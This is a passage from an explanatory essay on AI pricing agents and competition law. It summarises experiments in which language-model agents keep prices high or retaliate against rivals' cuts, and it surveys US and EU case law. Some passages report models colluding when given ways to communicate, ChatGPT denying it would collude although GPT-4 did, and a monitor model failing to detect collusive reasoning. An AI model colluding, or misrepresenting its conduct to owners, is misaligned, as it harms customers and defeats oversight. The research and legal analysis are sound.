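| A rival that copies its last price | Twice the cost | None | Yes |
| A rival that often undercuts | Twice the cost | Matches it in full | No, in 4 of 9 training runs |

The agent that trained against a price-matching rival learned never to undercut, because the rival matched every cut. But that rival never cut first, so the agent had no chance to learn how to respond to a cut. Two such agents keep prices high only because neither tries a lower price. The agent that trained against an undercutting rival learned to match its rival's latest price, since this earned more than keeping its own price high. When two copies of this agent compete, each matches the other's cuts, which deters cutting, although nothing in their training rewarded them for protecting a cartel. This could matter where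 competing shops buy the same model.

Both pairs charged twice their cost in nearly every period and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. An investigator with complete price records would see the same steady price in both markets, even though a price cut would increase profit in one and could lose money in the other.

Even the second pair enforced its high price weakly. Price cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable, while cuts of 20 per cent lost money. In five of the nine training runs, the pair failed to enforce a high price at all, and in two of those the copies kept undercutting each other in a price war.

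The agent would have done better during training if it had responded more harshly to price cuts. A costly price war would have stopped the rival from undercutting for ten periods, but the agent tried one at most 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cut. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to start the war in 49 of 50 runs, though they had 30 times as much experience. When Tran and Yu inserted price wars into the language model's training, it also learned to start them, but mostly did so only in situations like those where it had practised. What a model tries in training therefore limits which forms of punishment it can learn.

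Most firms would probably use a general-purpose model with a written prompt and no extra training in pricing. Tran and Yu tested nine such agents in the pricing game, and only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for cutting its price. It matched a 10 per cent cut in full, while a firm that considered only its current profit would have matched 37 per cent of the cut.

Many of the other models followed rules of thumb. When Tran and Yu multiplied all money amounts by ten, which should make no difference to a strategic seller, most open models changed their prices relative to the competitive and monopoly levels. Qwen3-8B went from well above the monopoly price to about the monopoly price, so its high prices had more to do with the size of the numbers in its prompt than with its rival.

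These findings weaken part of Fish and colleagues' case. An agent that follows its rival's price isn't necessarily punishing it. Tran and Yu told an open model to care only about the current period, so it had no reason to punish, but its price still followed its rival's twice as closely as GPT-4's had. Written plans are unreliable evidence of punishment too. Some open models also wrote about price wars or retaliation, in up to 16 per cent of their responses, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

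The two papers also seem to differ on GPT-5.2. Fish and colleagues say their main results hold for it, whereas Tran and Yu found cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions and average profits not reliably above the competitive level. Tran and Yu ran shorter sessions, of 100 to 150 periods instead of 300, and prices were still falling at period 100 in two of them. Eight very different sessions are too few to show how often the model would sustain high prices.

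### Trading agents

Tran and Yu applied the same test to their simulated financial market. Informed traders know what an asset is worth, other traders place random orders, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders. The more an informed trader buys, the higher the price it pays. Two competing informed traders each order 0.71 units for every unit of the asset's value. If they maximised their joint profit, they would each order 0.53 and earn an eighth more.

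According to Tran and Yu, an earlier study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji of Q-learning traders in this kind of market found two causes of restraint. When there is little random trading, the traders punish a rival that orders too much. When there is more, they can't reliably infer the rival's order from the price, and the restraint comes from the learning bias described earlier. Tran and Yu's own tests support the learning-bias explanation more strongly, because even in a market with less random trading, where the rival reacted when they forced a trader to place a large order, the order was still profitable.

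Language models that traded from a prompt showed no sign of punishing each other, except when Tran and Yu told them to. In 24 tests where the traders could see each other's orders, no punishment response was clearly above zero. Some outcomes still looked like those of a cartel, because many models barely adjusted their orders to the amount of random trading.

One small model, trained against copies of itself, learned to order exactly one unit for every unit of value. In a market with twice as much random trading, competing traders would each order 1.41 units per unit of value and cartel members 1.06, so the agent looked like part of a cartel. But it placed the same orders when it was the only informed trader. With the original amount of random trading, its rule would look more aggressive than a competing trader's.

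### Pricing agents in use today

Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, among the companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite Adams and colleagues, who found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Markups can grow for many reasons, such as better estimates of what each customer will pay, so this is weaker evidence of coordination than the comparison between German petrol stations with and without competitors. Keppo and colleagues note that pricing by language models is too recent for large-scale public data to be available. Nobody has yet shown that language models in commercial use keep prices high by coordinating.

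The experiments don't give a reliable estimate of how likely this is. Their markets, like Calvano and colleagues', are very simple, with two to five sellers that each have one product. A real shop sells many products, and its rivals run promotions and switch to new models. Lee expects the ranking of the four models to be out of date soon. Coordination may also be easier in real markets, because sellers in the experiments could communicate only through prices. When Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave language models other ways to communicate in a simulated business, the models used them to collude.

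An owner can't rule out collusion by asking the agent about it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the answer was no, but GPT-4, the model that produced that answer, had kept prices high in their experiment.

A forced price cut would be more informative. Tran and Yu suggest that an auditor could build a replica of a deployed agent's market and force the cut there, or force cuts in some real markets and compare them with similar markets without forced cuts. A firm can put a copy of its own agent in the replica, but it would normally have to guess how its rival's agent behaves.

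## Why does competition law require proof of an agreement?

Suppose an auditor forces a price cut in a replica of the kettle market and finds that one shop's agent punishes the other shop for charging less than €36. In the United States, that finding alone would not make either shop liable. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against price-fixing, forbids any "contract, combination . . ., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts read this as requiring an agreement, a meeting of minds between separate firms, and the auditor has shown how the price stays high without showing that the shops agreed to anything.

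### How US courts find an agreement

Rivals can form an agreement without speaking to each other. The classic example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939). Interstate, a cinema chain in Texas, was losing customers to cheaper cinemas that showed the same films later. In 1934 its manager sent eight film distributors an identical letter that named all eight as addressees. He wrote that Interstate would keep showing their films at its usual prices only if they made the later cinemas charge at least 25 cents and stop showing those films in double bills. Most of the independent cinemas that witnesses described charged 15 cents or less. All eight distributors accepted the terms for four of Interstate's six cities.

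The government had no evidence that the distributors had discussed the letter, but the Court still found a conspiracy. *The Seminal Conspiracy Cases*, a set of teaching notes on these decisions, explains why. A distributor that imposed the terms alone risked losing business from the later cinemas, but all eight could expect higher profits if they acted together. Each also knew that the others had received the same demand. The distributors called local managers as witnesses instead of the executives who would have known about a deal. The Court held that competitors conspire if they accept an invitation to a common plan, knowing that others are meant to join.

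Fifteen years later, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp.* (1954) that a jury may infer an agreement from parallel behaviour, but that such behaviour is neither conclusive proof nor an offence in itself. A new cinema in a suburb of Baltimore had asked the big distributors, one by one, for newly released films, and they all refused. The same companies had conspired over film releases before. But each had a reason to refuse regardless of what the others did, because the cinema could draw on less than a tenth of the area that a downtown cinema served. The jury found no conspiracy, and the Court let the verdict stand.

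One way to reconcile the two cases is to ask whether a firm would have acted as it did if it had expected to act alone. The kettle agents appear to fail this test, because charging €36 raises a shop's profit only if the other shop follows. A shop that charges €36 while its rival stays at €28 sells 16 kettles and makes €384, €128 less than it would make at €28.

However, this kind of mutual dependence does not by itself amount to an agreement. In *Brooke Group*, a case about cigarette prices, the U.S. Supreme Court (1993) described tacit collusion as firms sharing monopoly power by recognising that their pricing decisions depend on one another, and said this was "not in itself unlawful". The kettle shops have only each other's price lists, without the invitation to act together that Interstate's distributors had received.

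In *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (Souter, 2007), the Court applied the requirement from the start of a lawsuit, ruling that a complaint must include facts that suggest an earlier agreement. Customers had accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories and keep newcomers out, mainly because the companies had all behaved in the same way. Souter was worried that discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over documents, is so expensive in a large case that companies may settle even weak claims to avoid it.

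This requirement makes it hard to sue over AI agents, because the best evidence of what an agent does is in its instructions, code and logs, which its owner holds. A customer who knows only that both shops charge €36 normally needs discovery to see those records, but can't get discovery without facts that suggest an agreement. Public authorities can demand documents earlier, but they still have to prove an agreement.

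Even full discovery may not help customers prove an agreement, as Posner (2015) showed in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*. Customers accused four mobile networks, which they said sold 90 per cent of US text messaging, of fixing the price of single messages. Between 2005 and 2008, the networks had raised that price from 5 cents or less to 20 cents in ten separate steps, while costs were falling. They also met through a trade association. After three years of discovery, the customers relied mostly on an email in which a T-Mobile employee called his company's latest increase "colusive".

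Posner thought the emails pointed to tacit collusion. The same employee had written earlier that T-Mobile didn't have to follow the other networks' increases, which would have been an odd remark if T-Mobile had promised to follow them. The court ruled for the networks. In Posner's view, a firm may raise its price expecting its rivals to do the same, provided it does not communicate with them about it.

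The notes that AI agents write could have the same legal effect. Suppose an agent that sets a shop's kettle prices writes in its log, "stay at €36, because the other shop matches every cut". An economist would read that as strong evidence of tacit collusion. In a US court it could help the shop, because it gives a reason for the high price that doesn't involve an agreement.

### Plus factors

Lawyers use the term "plus factors" for evidence beyond parallel conduct from which a court may infer an agreement. There is no fixed list. The table applies some common plus factors to two kettle agents that never communicate.

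| Plus factor | What an investigator would find | Does it suggest an agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| A motive to collude | Each shop makes €64 a day more at €36 than at €28. | Hardly, since almost any two rivals would gain from higher prices. |
| Conduct that would not pay if the firm acted alone | A shop that raises its price to €36 alone loses €128 a day. | Only weakly, because the agent may have learned that its rival follows. |
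| Higher prices despite lower costs | The price stays at €36 after kettles become cheaper to make. | Only weakly, because tacit collusion has the same effect. |
| A sudden joint change in pricing | Prices rise over several weeks. | No. |
| Contact between the firms | The agents read only public prices. | No. |

Posner considers several other signs, such as market shares that never change and a surge in competition over things other than price. He concludes that all of them fit both tacit and explicit collusion. Their absence makes both kinds less likely, but a court can't use these signs to tell one from the other.

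Timing may become less useful as evidence when software sets prices. In the text messaging case, the networks' prices differed for months at a time, and there were long gaps between trade association meetings and price increases. Posner counted both facts in the networks' favour, because simultaneous increases would have suggested a plan. People need time to notice a rival's new price, decide what to do and get approval. Two agents that check prices every minute could raise theirs almost simultaneously without any plan, so the timing would be much weaker evidence that their owners had agreed.

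An investigator might therefore do better to look at what the owners did. If the two shopkeepers had told each other how they planned to set up their agents, that conversation would be evidence of an agreement, even if the agents only read public prices. Each later price could also be part of the offence. As *The Seminal Conspiracy Cases* recounts, the Supreme Court held in *American Tobacco* (1946) that the ban covers even wholly innocent acts if they help to carry out a conspiracy. US courts can therefore treat lawful acts as parts of one offence, but only after finding an agreement that connects them.

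### Why not ban the high price itself?

Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor, gave the best-known defence of the rule in 1962. He argued that a seller with few competitors is behaving rationally when it considers how they will respond to its price, just as it has to consider its costs. To stop this, a court would have to either order the seller to ignore its rivals, which no sensible manager could do, or set the price itself. Turner concluded, in a line that Souter quotes, that "mere interdependence of basic price decisions is not conspiracy".

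Richard Posner, then a law professor, disagreed in a 1969 article. He argued that firms choose high prices deliberately. When one firm holds back from cutting its price and the others see this and do the same, their conduct is close to an offer and an acceptance. He concluded that courts could apply Section 1 to tacit collusion and that economic evidence, such as prices and output, could prove it.

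Louis Kaplow, also at Harvard, defended a similar position in his 2013 book *Competition Policy and Price Fixing*, arguing that customers lose the same amount whether or not the sellers talked. He also noted that firms have the least need to talk in markets where coordination is easiest, so a rule that looks for communication may miss the markets where high prices are most likely.

Panner (2018), who represented Verizon in the text messaging case, notes that Kaplow singled out Posner's 1969 article for praise. But by 2015 Posner was a judge, and he rejected Kaplow's proposal. He asked how a seller would know what price it could charge if tacit collusion were illegal. It might have to show that its price only covered its costs plus a reasonable profit, and competition law would turn into the kind of price regulation once common for public utilities. A firm entering a market with high prices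 would also break the law by charging the going rate, so the rule could discourage the firms most likely to bring prices down.

Posner's other objection was that a ban on tacit collusion might oblige firms to pursue "sleepers", his term for customers who stay with one seller out of habit. Each firm may avoid offering discounts to its rivals' sleepers because it fears retaliation. Under such a ban, a court would have to decide how hard firms must try to win these customers. Posner argued that ordering competitors to compete is very different from forbidding them to agree not to compete.

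### Do these arguments apply to software?

Software weakens Turner's argument more than Posner's. Turner's claim that nobody could obey an order to ignore a competitor's price is no longer true. A manager can't forget the price on command, but a programmer can remove it from the data an agent receives. A court could order that change and check that the shop had made it.

But obeying the order would not necessarily lower the price. As earlier examples showed, software that misreads demand or adds a fixed markup can set a price of €36 without using the other shop's price. And an agent without access to its rival's price can't respond when the rival finds a cheaper supplier and permanently lowers its price.

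A court could issue a narrower order that bans punishment but leaves the agent free to respond in other ways. In the kettle market, a shop maximising only today's profit should charge €21 plus a quarter of its rival's price. If the rival cuts its price from €36 to €30, the shop's best price falls from €30 to €28.50, or 25 cents for every euro of the cut. An agent that responds much more strongly gives up profit today, perhaps to discourage future cuts.

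To enforce that order, the court would need to know the 25-cent figure, which depends on exactly how customers respond to both prices. In a real market, each side's economists would offer a different estimate. The court would also be telling a shop not to lower its price too much. The U.S. Supreme Court raised a similar concern in *Brooke Group*, where a cigarette maker was accused of selling below cost to discipline a cheaper rival. The Court warned that if such claims were too easy to win, competition lawsuits could themselves keep prices high.

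Posner's question about the lawful price is harder to answer. We can calculate the kettle shops' competitive price of €28 only because the example supplies a formula for demand. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper that favours much stricter rules for pricing agents, concedes that the extent of collusion in a real market can't be measured from profits because nobody knows the demand formula. A better agent might estimate the competitive price more accurately, but its owner could still be penalised for an honest mistake.

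Software might help the other side of the debate by providing better evidence. Posner's 1969 proposal and Kaplow's both require courts to infer from market data how firms respond to each other, and the data usually fit several explanations. With a software agent, forcing a price cut and observing the response could help to settle whether the agent punishes such cuts, provided it has not changed since the period in question.

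Reading the agent's reasoning is a poor substitute for such a test. In the position paper's experiments with DeepSeek-R1, researchers steered the agents towards either very collusive or very competitive pricing, and another language model could not detect a difference in their written reasoning. Investigators who rely on this reasoning may therefore miss collusion, although a more careful reader or a better detector might do better.

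The paper also argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people only because it is difficult and unstable, and that AI agents have made it easy. *Brooke Group* gives some support to the first claim, since the Supreme Court thought that firms would struggle to coordinate through ambiguous signals. But that difficulty isn't the whole case for the rule. Posner wrote that tacit collusion seems to be common and still opposed a ban. Turner's argument was about what a court could order, which doesn't depend on how often firms collude. "Easy" is also too strong, because the experiments with language models described earlier had mixed results.

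### Other US laws

Section 2 of the Sherman Act can apply to a single firm, with no agreement, but it covers only monopolies and attempts to create them. If each kettle shop sells half the town's kettles, neither has a monopoly. In *American Tobacco*, none of the three cigarette companies was large enough on its own, although together they sold between 68 and 91 per cent of the country's cigarettes during the 1930s. *The Seminal Conspiracy Cases* explains that the court could add up their shares because the companies had conspired. The kettle shops have no agreement, so a court can't simply combine their shares, even though they add up to 100 per cent.

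Merger law helps a little more. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Brooke Group* that the risk of coordinated pricing can be a reason to block a merger. Authorities can block a merger that would leave a market with only two sellers, but they can't use merger law to stop coordinated pricing in a market that already has only two.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act looks more promising, because it bans "unfair methods of competition" and Congress deliberately left the phrase undefined. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to use it against practices that were harmful only in combination. Four companies made the lead additives that refiners put in petrol. They quoted prices that included delivery, and the two largest also gave customers extra notice of price increases and promised that no other buyer would pay less. The FTC accepted that the companies had not agreed on any of this,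 that each practice had a legitimate purpose and that none was unfair by itself. It ruled against the two largest because the practices together made it easier to keep prices high.

In *E.I. du Pont De Nemours & Co. v. F.T.C.* (Mansfield, 1984), the appeals court set that order aside. It held that the FTC needed to show more than a harmful effect. When firms have acted independently, there must at least be evidence that a firm intended to restrict competition or had no legitimate business reason for its conduct. The additive makers had obvious business reasons. Ethyl, one of the two largest, had begun the practices when it was the only producer, with no competitors to coordinate with.

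The kettle shops would probably pass this test too. Each told its agent to earn as much as possible, and watching competitors' prices is a normal part of running a shop. A shop might fail if its owner had told the agent to lose money for a week whenever its rival charged less than €36, because the owner might struggle to show a legitimate purpose for that instruction. Section 5 could also cover software that an owner designed to draw competitors into raising their prices. The FTC has investigated Amazon's pricing algorithms on a similar suspicion.

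### Concerted practices in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements and "concerted practices". The EU's highest court defines a concerted practice as coordination in which firms, without reaching an agreement, knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Firms can adapt to what their competitors do or are likely to do, but they are not allowed to have direct or indirect contact that influences a competitor's conduct or reveals their own plans.

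The EU ban on concerted practices makes some exchanges of information easier to prosecute than they are under the US rule, but it doesn't cover simple observation. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the European Commission had accused pulp producers of coordinating the prices they announced to customers each quarter. The court's experts found that the structure and openness of the market could explain why the prices moved together. The court held that parallel conduct doesn't prove a concerted practice unless coordination is the only plausible explanation, and it annulled most of the Commission's decision. When two agents each learn from public prices, that learning is another plausible explanation for parallel pricing.

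The contact can happen through a computer system. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message about a plan to cap online discounts at 3 per cent and later changed the system to apply the cap. The court held that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part unless it objected publicly, reported the plan to the authorities or produced other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving larger discounts. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it.

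*Eturas* does not directly settle whether a company counts as knowing about a message that only its AI agent has read, because the case concerned messages to travel agencies run by people. Suppose a booking system sends a message like the one in that case to a shop's agent, which reads it and adjusts the shop's prices, but no person at the shop ever sees it. A court could treat the agent's knowledge as the shop's, because the shop chose to let the agent handle its messages. It could also decide that the presumption requires a person who knew and failed to object.

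Article 102, which bans the abuse of a dominant position, offers a route that doesn't need any contact. Unlike Section 2 of the Sherman Act, it expressly covers abuse by "one or more undertakings", so several firms can be dominant together. *Airtours* (2002), a case about a merger between British package-holiday companies, set three conditions for this kind of collective dominance, and EU courts later used them under Article 102:

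1. Each firm can see what the others are doing well enough to notice if one of them departs from the common policy.
2. The firms have a lasting reason not to depart from it, usually because the others would retaliate.
3. Customers and outside competitors can't undo the result.

These conditions are close to the economic theory of punishment. The kettle shops meet the first, because each agent sees the other's price several times a day. A forced price cut could provide evidence for the second. The third depends on whether another seller could open in the town or deliver kettles from elsewhere for less than €36.

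Even if the shops met all three conditions, an authority would still have to prove an abuse, because dominance alone is not illegal. Unlike US law, Article 102 lists unfair selling prices as an abuse, but the authority would have to show that €36 was unfair, which is a version of Posner's problem of finding the lawful price. If the shops each used a fixed markup and neither would retaliate, they would also fail the second condition, although customers would pay the same €36.

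### Four kinds of algorithmic coordination

The competition law scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke divide coordination through algorithms into four scenarios. The table compares how US and EU law treat them. UK law has prohibitions very similar to Articles 101 and 102.

| Scenario | What happens | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | People agree on prices and use software to carry out the deal. | Illegal under Section 1 | Illegal under Article 101 |
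| Hub and spoke | Competitors rely on the same supplier or algorithm to set their prices. | Illegal if there is an agreement among the competitors | Illegal if they knowingly coordinate through the supplier |
| Predictable agent | Each firm separately installs software that responds to rivals in a predictable way. | Usually lawful; Section 5 might apply if the FTC can prove intent | Usually lawful; Article 102 might apply |
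| Digital eye | Agents learn by themselves to keep prices high. | Lawful without an agreement | Lawful without contact; Article 102 might apply |

The messenger scenario is the simplest because people make the agreement themselves and use software to carry it out. For example, sellers of posters on Amazon agreed not to undercut each other and used repricing software to keep to the deal. The US Department of Justice prosecuted some of those involved, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority fined one of the companies. The hub-and-spoke scenario is harder because it is not obvious whether buying the same software can amount to an agreement.

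The last two scenarios differ in what the owner knows. A shopkeeper who sets an agent to match every price cut within a minute, expecting this to discourage cuts, has made a deliberate choice that an investigator might be able to prove. If the agent learns the same response by trial and error, the shopkeeper may never find out. Neither shopkeeper has agreed to anything, so the difference has little effect under Section 1. It could matter more under Section 5, where intent can count.

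Recent official action in the United States has mostly concerned firms with some connection to each other. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* cites the Justice Department's scrutiny of software that uses competitors' non-public data, and argues that existing law can handle such cases because sharing data is itself evidence of a conspiracy. It also cites a 2025 California law that protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. Making it easier to start a lawsuit would help customers obtain an agent's records, but independent pricing would still not count as an agreement.

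Owners can't escape liability by blaming the software. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it, much like an employee. The kettle shops would therefore be responsible for a deal that their agents made by exchanging messages. But if the agents only watched each other's prices, the shops would not be liable, because a shopkeeper who did the same thing in person would have broken no rule.

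The UK authority can also order firms to change how they operate if a market investigation finds that some feature of the market harms competition, even if no firm has broken the law. It can't fine the kettle shops for having charged €36, but it could require them to change how their agents set prices.

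## When does using the same pricing software count as an agreement?

Suppose both kettle shops buy their pricing software from the same supplier, and the software recommends €36 to each. Each shop has a contract with the supplier, but under US law the shops are fixing prices only if they also have an agreement with each other.

Lawyers picture the arrangement as a wheel. The supplier is the hub, the competing shops are the spokes, and an agreement among the shops is the rim. If there is a rim, the arrangement is a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, which is an agreement among competitors made through a common party instead of direct contact. In *Interstate Circuit*, the 1939 cinema case, the cinema chain was the hub, and the eight distributors formed the rim by accepting terms that each knew the others had received.

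Whether the competitors have agreed with each other (the rim) matters a lot because price-fixing among competitors is illegal "per se", meaning that a court doesn't ask whether prices rose or whether the firms had good reasons. Most other agreements, including those between a supplier and its customers, fall under the "rule of reason", where the court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. If the supplier tells each kettle shop that the other will charge whatever the software recommends as long as both do, and both sign up, they have probably formed a rim without speaking. Shops that each buy the software because it has good reviews have not formed one.

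### Two lawsuits over the same hotel software

Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City brought separate lawsuits over the same pricing products, which hotels license from Cendyn. The main product, GuestRev, forecasts demand and recommends room prices. Cendyn acquired it in 2019 by buying its developer, Rainmaker. Caesars was a defendant in both cases.

Trial judges dismissed both lawsuits before discovery, so the appeals courts had to assume the guests' factual allegations were true and decide whether they were enough to support a case. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, revived the claim.

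| | *Gibson* (Las Vegas) | *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City) |
|---|---|---|
| Data from each hotel | Its own non-public prices and occupancy, supplied continuously | The same |
| Use of that data | The guests did not claim that Cendyn used one hotel's data in another's recommendations. | The guests claimed that the software processed all the hotels' data together. |
| Recommendations followed | 90 per cent, according to Cendyn's marketing; the rate at these hotels is unknown | 90 per cent, which the guests said included these hotels |
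| Departing from a recommendation | Only staff with permission could do it. | Staff needed permission, and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they did it. |
| Agreement among the hotels | The guests claimed one at first but dropped the point on appeal. | The guests claimed that each hotel knew the others were supplying data and would not undercut it. |

### Why the Las Vegas claim failed

The Las Vegas guests first made a hub-and-spoke claim. The trial judge found no facts that suggested an agreement among the hotels, and the guests gave up their appeal on that point. The Ninth Circuit therefore never decided whether they had alleged such an agreement. It considered only their other claim, that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had raised prices "in the aggregate".

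The guests were asking for an aggregation rule, a legal rule that judges several acts together, here because of their combined effect. The court refused, holding that competition law has no mechanism for adding up independent contracts like these. Under an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, each contract would first have to affect competition on its own. The guests pointed out that every hotel had raised its prices. The court replied that higher prices can result from a loss of competition, but one hotel's independent decision to charge more does not itself harm competition.

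The court explained why the licences were harmless by imagining a research firm that studies hotel guests in Las Vegas. Several hotels hire the firm, learn that guests like to sleep late, and start charging extra for a later check-out. Prices rise, but each hotel still wants to take guests from the others. The court added that a Cendyn licence required a hotel to pay for software but left it free to set its own room prices. Hotels might follow most of the software's recommendations simply because they trusted them or found it convenient.

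Pricing software is less like research than it seems. Knowing that guests sleep late doesn't help a hotel respond to a rival's price cut, but pricing software may recommend a response. If two hotels' programs match each other's cuts, neither hotel gains much by cutting, even though both licences allow it. The guests would probably have lost their case anyway, because US law lets firms adapt to each other's prices if they do so independently.

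The court left some questions open in its footnotes. Its analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared hotels' confidential information. Hotels could also break the law by agreeing to follow non-binding recommendations. The court did not decide whether a firm restrains trade when it lets an outside company make binding pricing decisions for it. That last question matters more for AI agents than it did for GuestRev, since an agent may set prices without waiting for anyone to accept them.

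### Why the Atlantic City claim survived

The Atlantic City guests described much more contact through the hub. They claimed that Cendyn had told the casino-hotels that if they all adopted its software, a single algorithm would give them access to one another's current data, and prices would rise significantly. A former Cendyn executive had publicly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom", and the guests said that Cendyn had led discussions with casino managers about avoiding price wars.

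The guests also relied on the economics of casinos. According to their figures, the casino-hotels rented 5 per cent fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 but charged 25 per cent more for them, so room revenue rose by about 19 per cent. That might suit an ordinary hotel, but a casino with empty rooms also has fewer gamblers, and the guests said that casinos had traditionally kept rooms cheap for this reason. A casino with falling occupancy would normally cut its prices, so the Third Circuit thought the higher prices made sense only if each casino was confident that the others would not undercut it.

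The court went too far when it said it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion. Each casino might have learned from experience that the others matched price cuts and so kept its own prices up, which would be lawful tacit collusion. Visitors might also have become willing to pay more. The court itself acknowledged that in a market with few sellers, a motive to collude and a failure to cut prices may show only that the firms watch each other. The alleged exchange of non-public data better supports the court's conclusion.

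The casinos argued that their conduct was hardly parallel because they had adopted the software at different times over 14 years. The court instead considered their continued use of the software while prices rose. It added that software that learns might become able to coordinate prices only after later users began supplying their data.

The casinos also stressed that they could override any recommendation. The court answered that firms can fix a price without always charging it, although the guests' case might fail if the casinos had routinely ignored the software.

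The trial judge had also criticised the guests for not explaining how the software combined the casinos' data. The Third Circuit held that, before discovery, customers can't be expected to describe how a company's private software works. The ruling should also make it easier to sue over AI agents. The guests still have to prove their claims, including that Cendyn pooled the data.

### Why non-public data matters

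Anyone can look up a hotel's advertised price, but not its occupancy or a discount it has privately offered a large group. Software with access to every hotel's current records could detect such a discount immediately. As in the earlier example of two firms sharing a high price, the high price is easier to sustain when price cuts are more likely to be detected.

Better information can also make high prices harder to sustain. The Third Circuit cites research by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that accurate demand forecasts make undercutting more tempting when customers are willing to pay a lot. Suppose both firms in the example know that profits will double today and then return to normal. A firm that undercuts today gains an extra 12 instead of 6, but still loses 4 in each later period. If the rival detects every cut, the weight each firm must give to future profit to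 keep its price high rises from 0.6 to 12/(12 + 4) = 0.75.

Pooled data does not always make collusion easier. It still matters legally because firms have difficulty giving an innocent reason for sharing it. A hotel has obvious reasons to want good pricing advice, but the Third Circuit thought that firms rarely have a legitimate business reason to let competitors benefit from their sensitive information. Although US law allows some exchanges of information between competitors, a court can treat an exchange as evidence of an agreement.

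### Do the two rulings conflict?

Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the two appeals courts that could lead the Supreme Court to step in. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) instead sees an emerging consensus. In its view, courts tend to let a case proceed if customers claim that competitors' sensitive data was pooled and shaped the software's recommendations. Without that claim, courts tend to reject allegations of an agreement among competitors.

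The second reading fits the opinions better. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on a hub-and-spoke claim, and it said that shared confidential data might have changed its analysis. A clearer conflict would need a case in which customers claim that competitors agreed to follow the same software but don't claim that the software pooled their data.

Still, the outcome seems to depend heavily on how lawyers draft a complaint. Both groups of guests sued over products from the same supplier, and neither had seen how the software worked. The group that claimed the data was pooled can now ask for records that may show whether it was, while the other group's lawsuit is over.

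The Supreme Court refused to hear the Las Vegas guests' case on 20 April 2026, which does not mean it agreed with the ruling against them. *Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit* (Santoni, 2026) reported on 5 October that the Third Circuit had refused the Atlantic City casinos' request to reconsider its decision. The casinos normally have 90 days from that refusal to petition the Supreme Court, and no petition had been found by early October.

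### The RealPage settlement

The US government's main case on shared pricing software is against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, many of whom compete for the same tenants. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and in January 2025 added six large landlords, including Greystar and Willow Bridge. It accused them of violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

The government argues that RealPage's software did harm in two ways. It used current, non-public lease information that landlords gave RealPage to recommend rents to their competitors, and it had features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents or kept competing landlords' rents in line. ProPublica reports that prosecutors said one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25 per cent within 11 months. We can't tell from that figure alone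 how much of the increase the software caused, since rents may have been rising anyway. A lawyer for RealPage said the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer empty homes.

In November 2025, RealPage agreed to a settlement that bars its software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents and ends practices that aligned the prices of competing landlords, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). RealPage must also accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government in its case against the landlords. The company pays no financial penalty, according to Real Estate News's *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). Some of the landlords, including Willow Bridge, settled separately.

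RealPage's software can't use any of competitors' non-public information when it recommends a rent, but RealPage can still train its models on non-public data that is at least 12 months old. A model can learn from old records that demand falls in winter, for example, but not that a competitor across the street offered a free month yesterday. The models also can't estimate the effect of location more finely than by state, which should stop them from learning how much tenants in one neighbourhood will pay.

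RealPage can therefore sell the same software to competing landlords and recommend rents based on public information and each landlord's own records. Two landlords whose software reads public rents might end up with high rents in the same way as the kettle shops. The ban on features that align competitors' rents could prevent some of this, but only if someone can trace the pattern to a particular feature. A settlement also binds only its parties, so it doesn't establish what the law requires of other software suppliers.

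The government has taken a broader view of the law in other cases. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) describes the government's argument that competitors can break the law without agreeing directly with each other, if a supplier invites them to act together and they accept by signing contracts with it. In this view, software that recommends only a starting price can be illegal even if the competitors' final prices differ.

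A Justice Department official has since said that the door to criminal enforcement "is open" when competitors use the same pricing tool knowing that it will use their sensitive data to set each other's prices, according to Kelley Drye's *McDonald's AI Pricing Lawsuit Highlights Growing Antitrust Risk* (2026). In the lawsuit, a customer claims that McDonald's presses its franchisees, the separate businesses that run many of its restaurants, to use a tool that recommends menu prices based on one another's sales data. McDonald's denies this and says that the tools are optional and franchisees set their own prices.

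### State laws

Some US states have passed laws on shared pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price. The definition doesn't distinguish public from non-public data, so it would cover two kettle shops that use the same software to read each other's public price lists.

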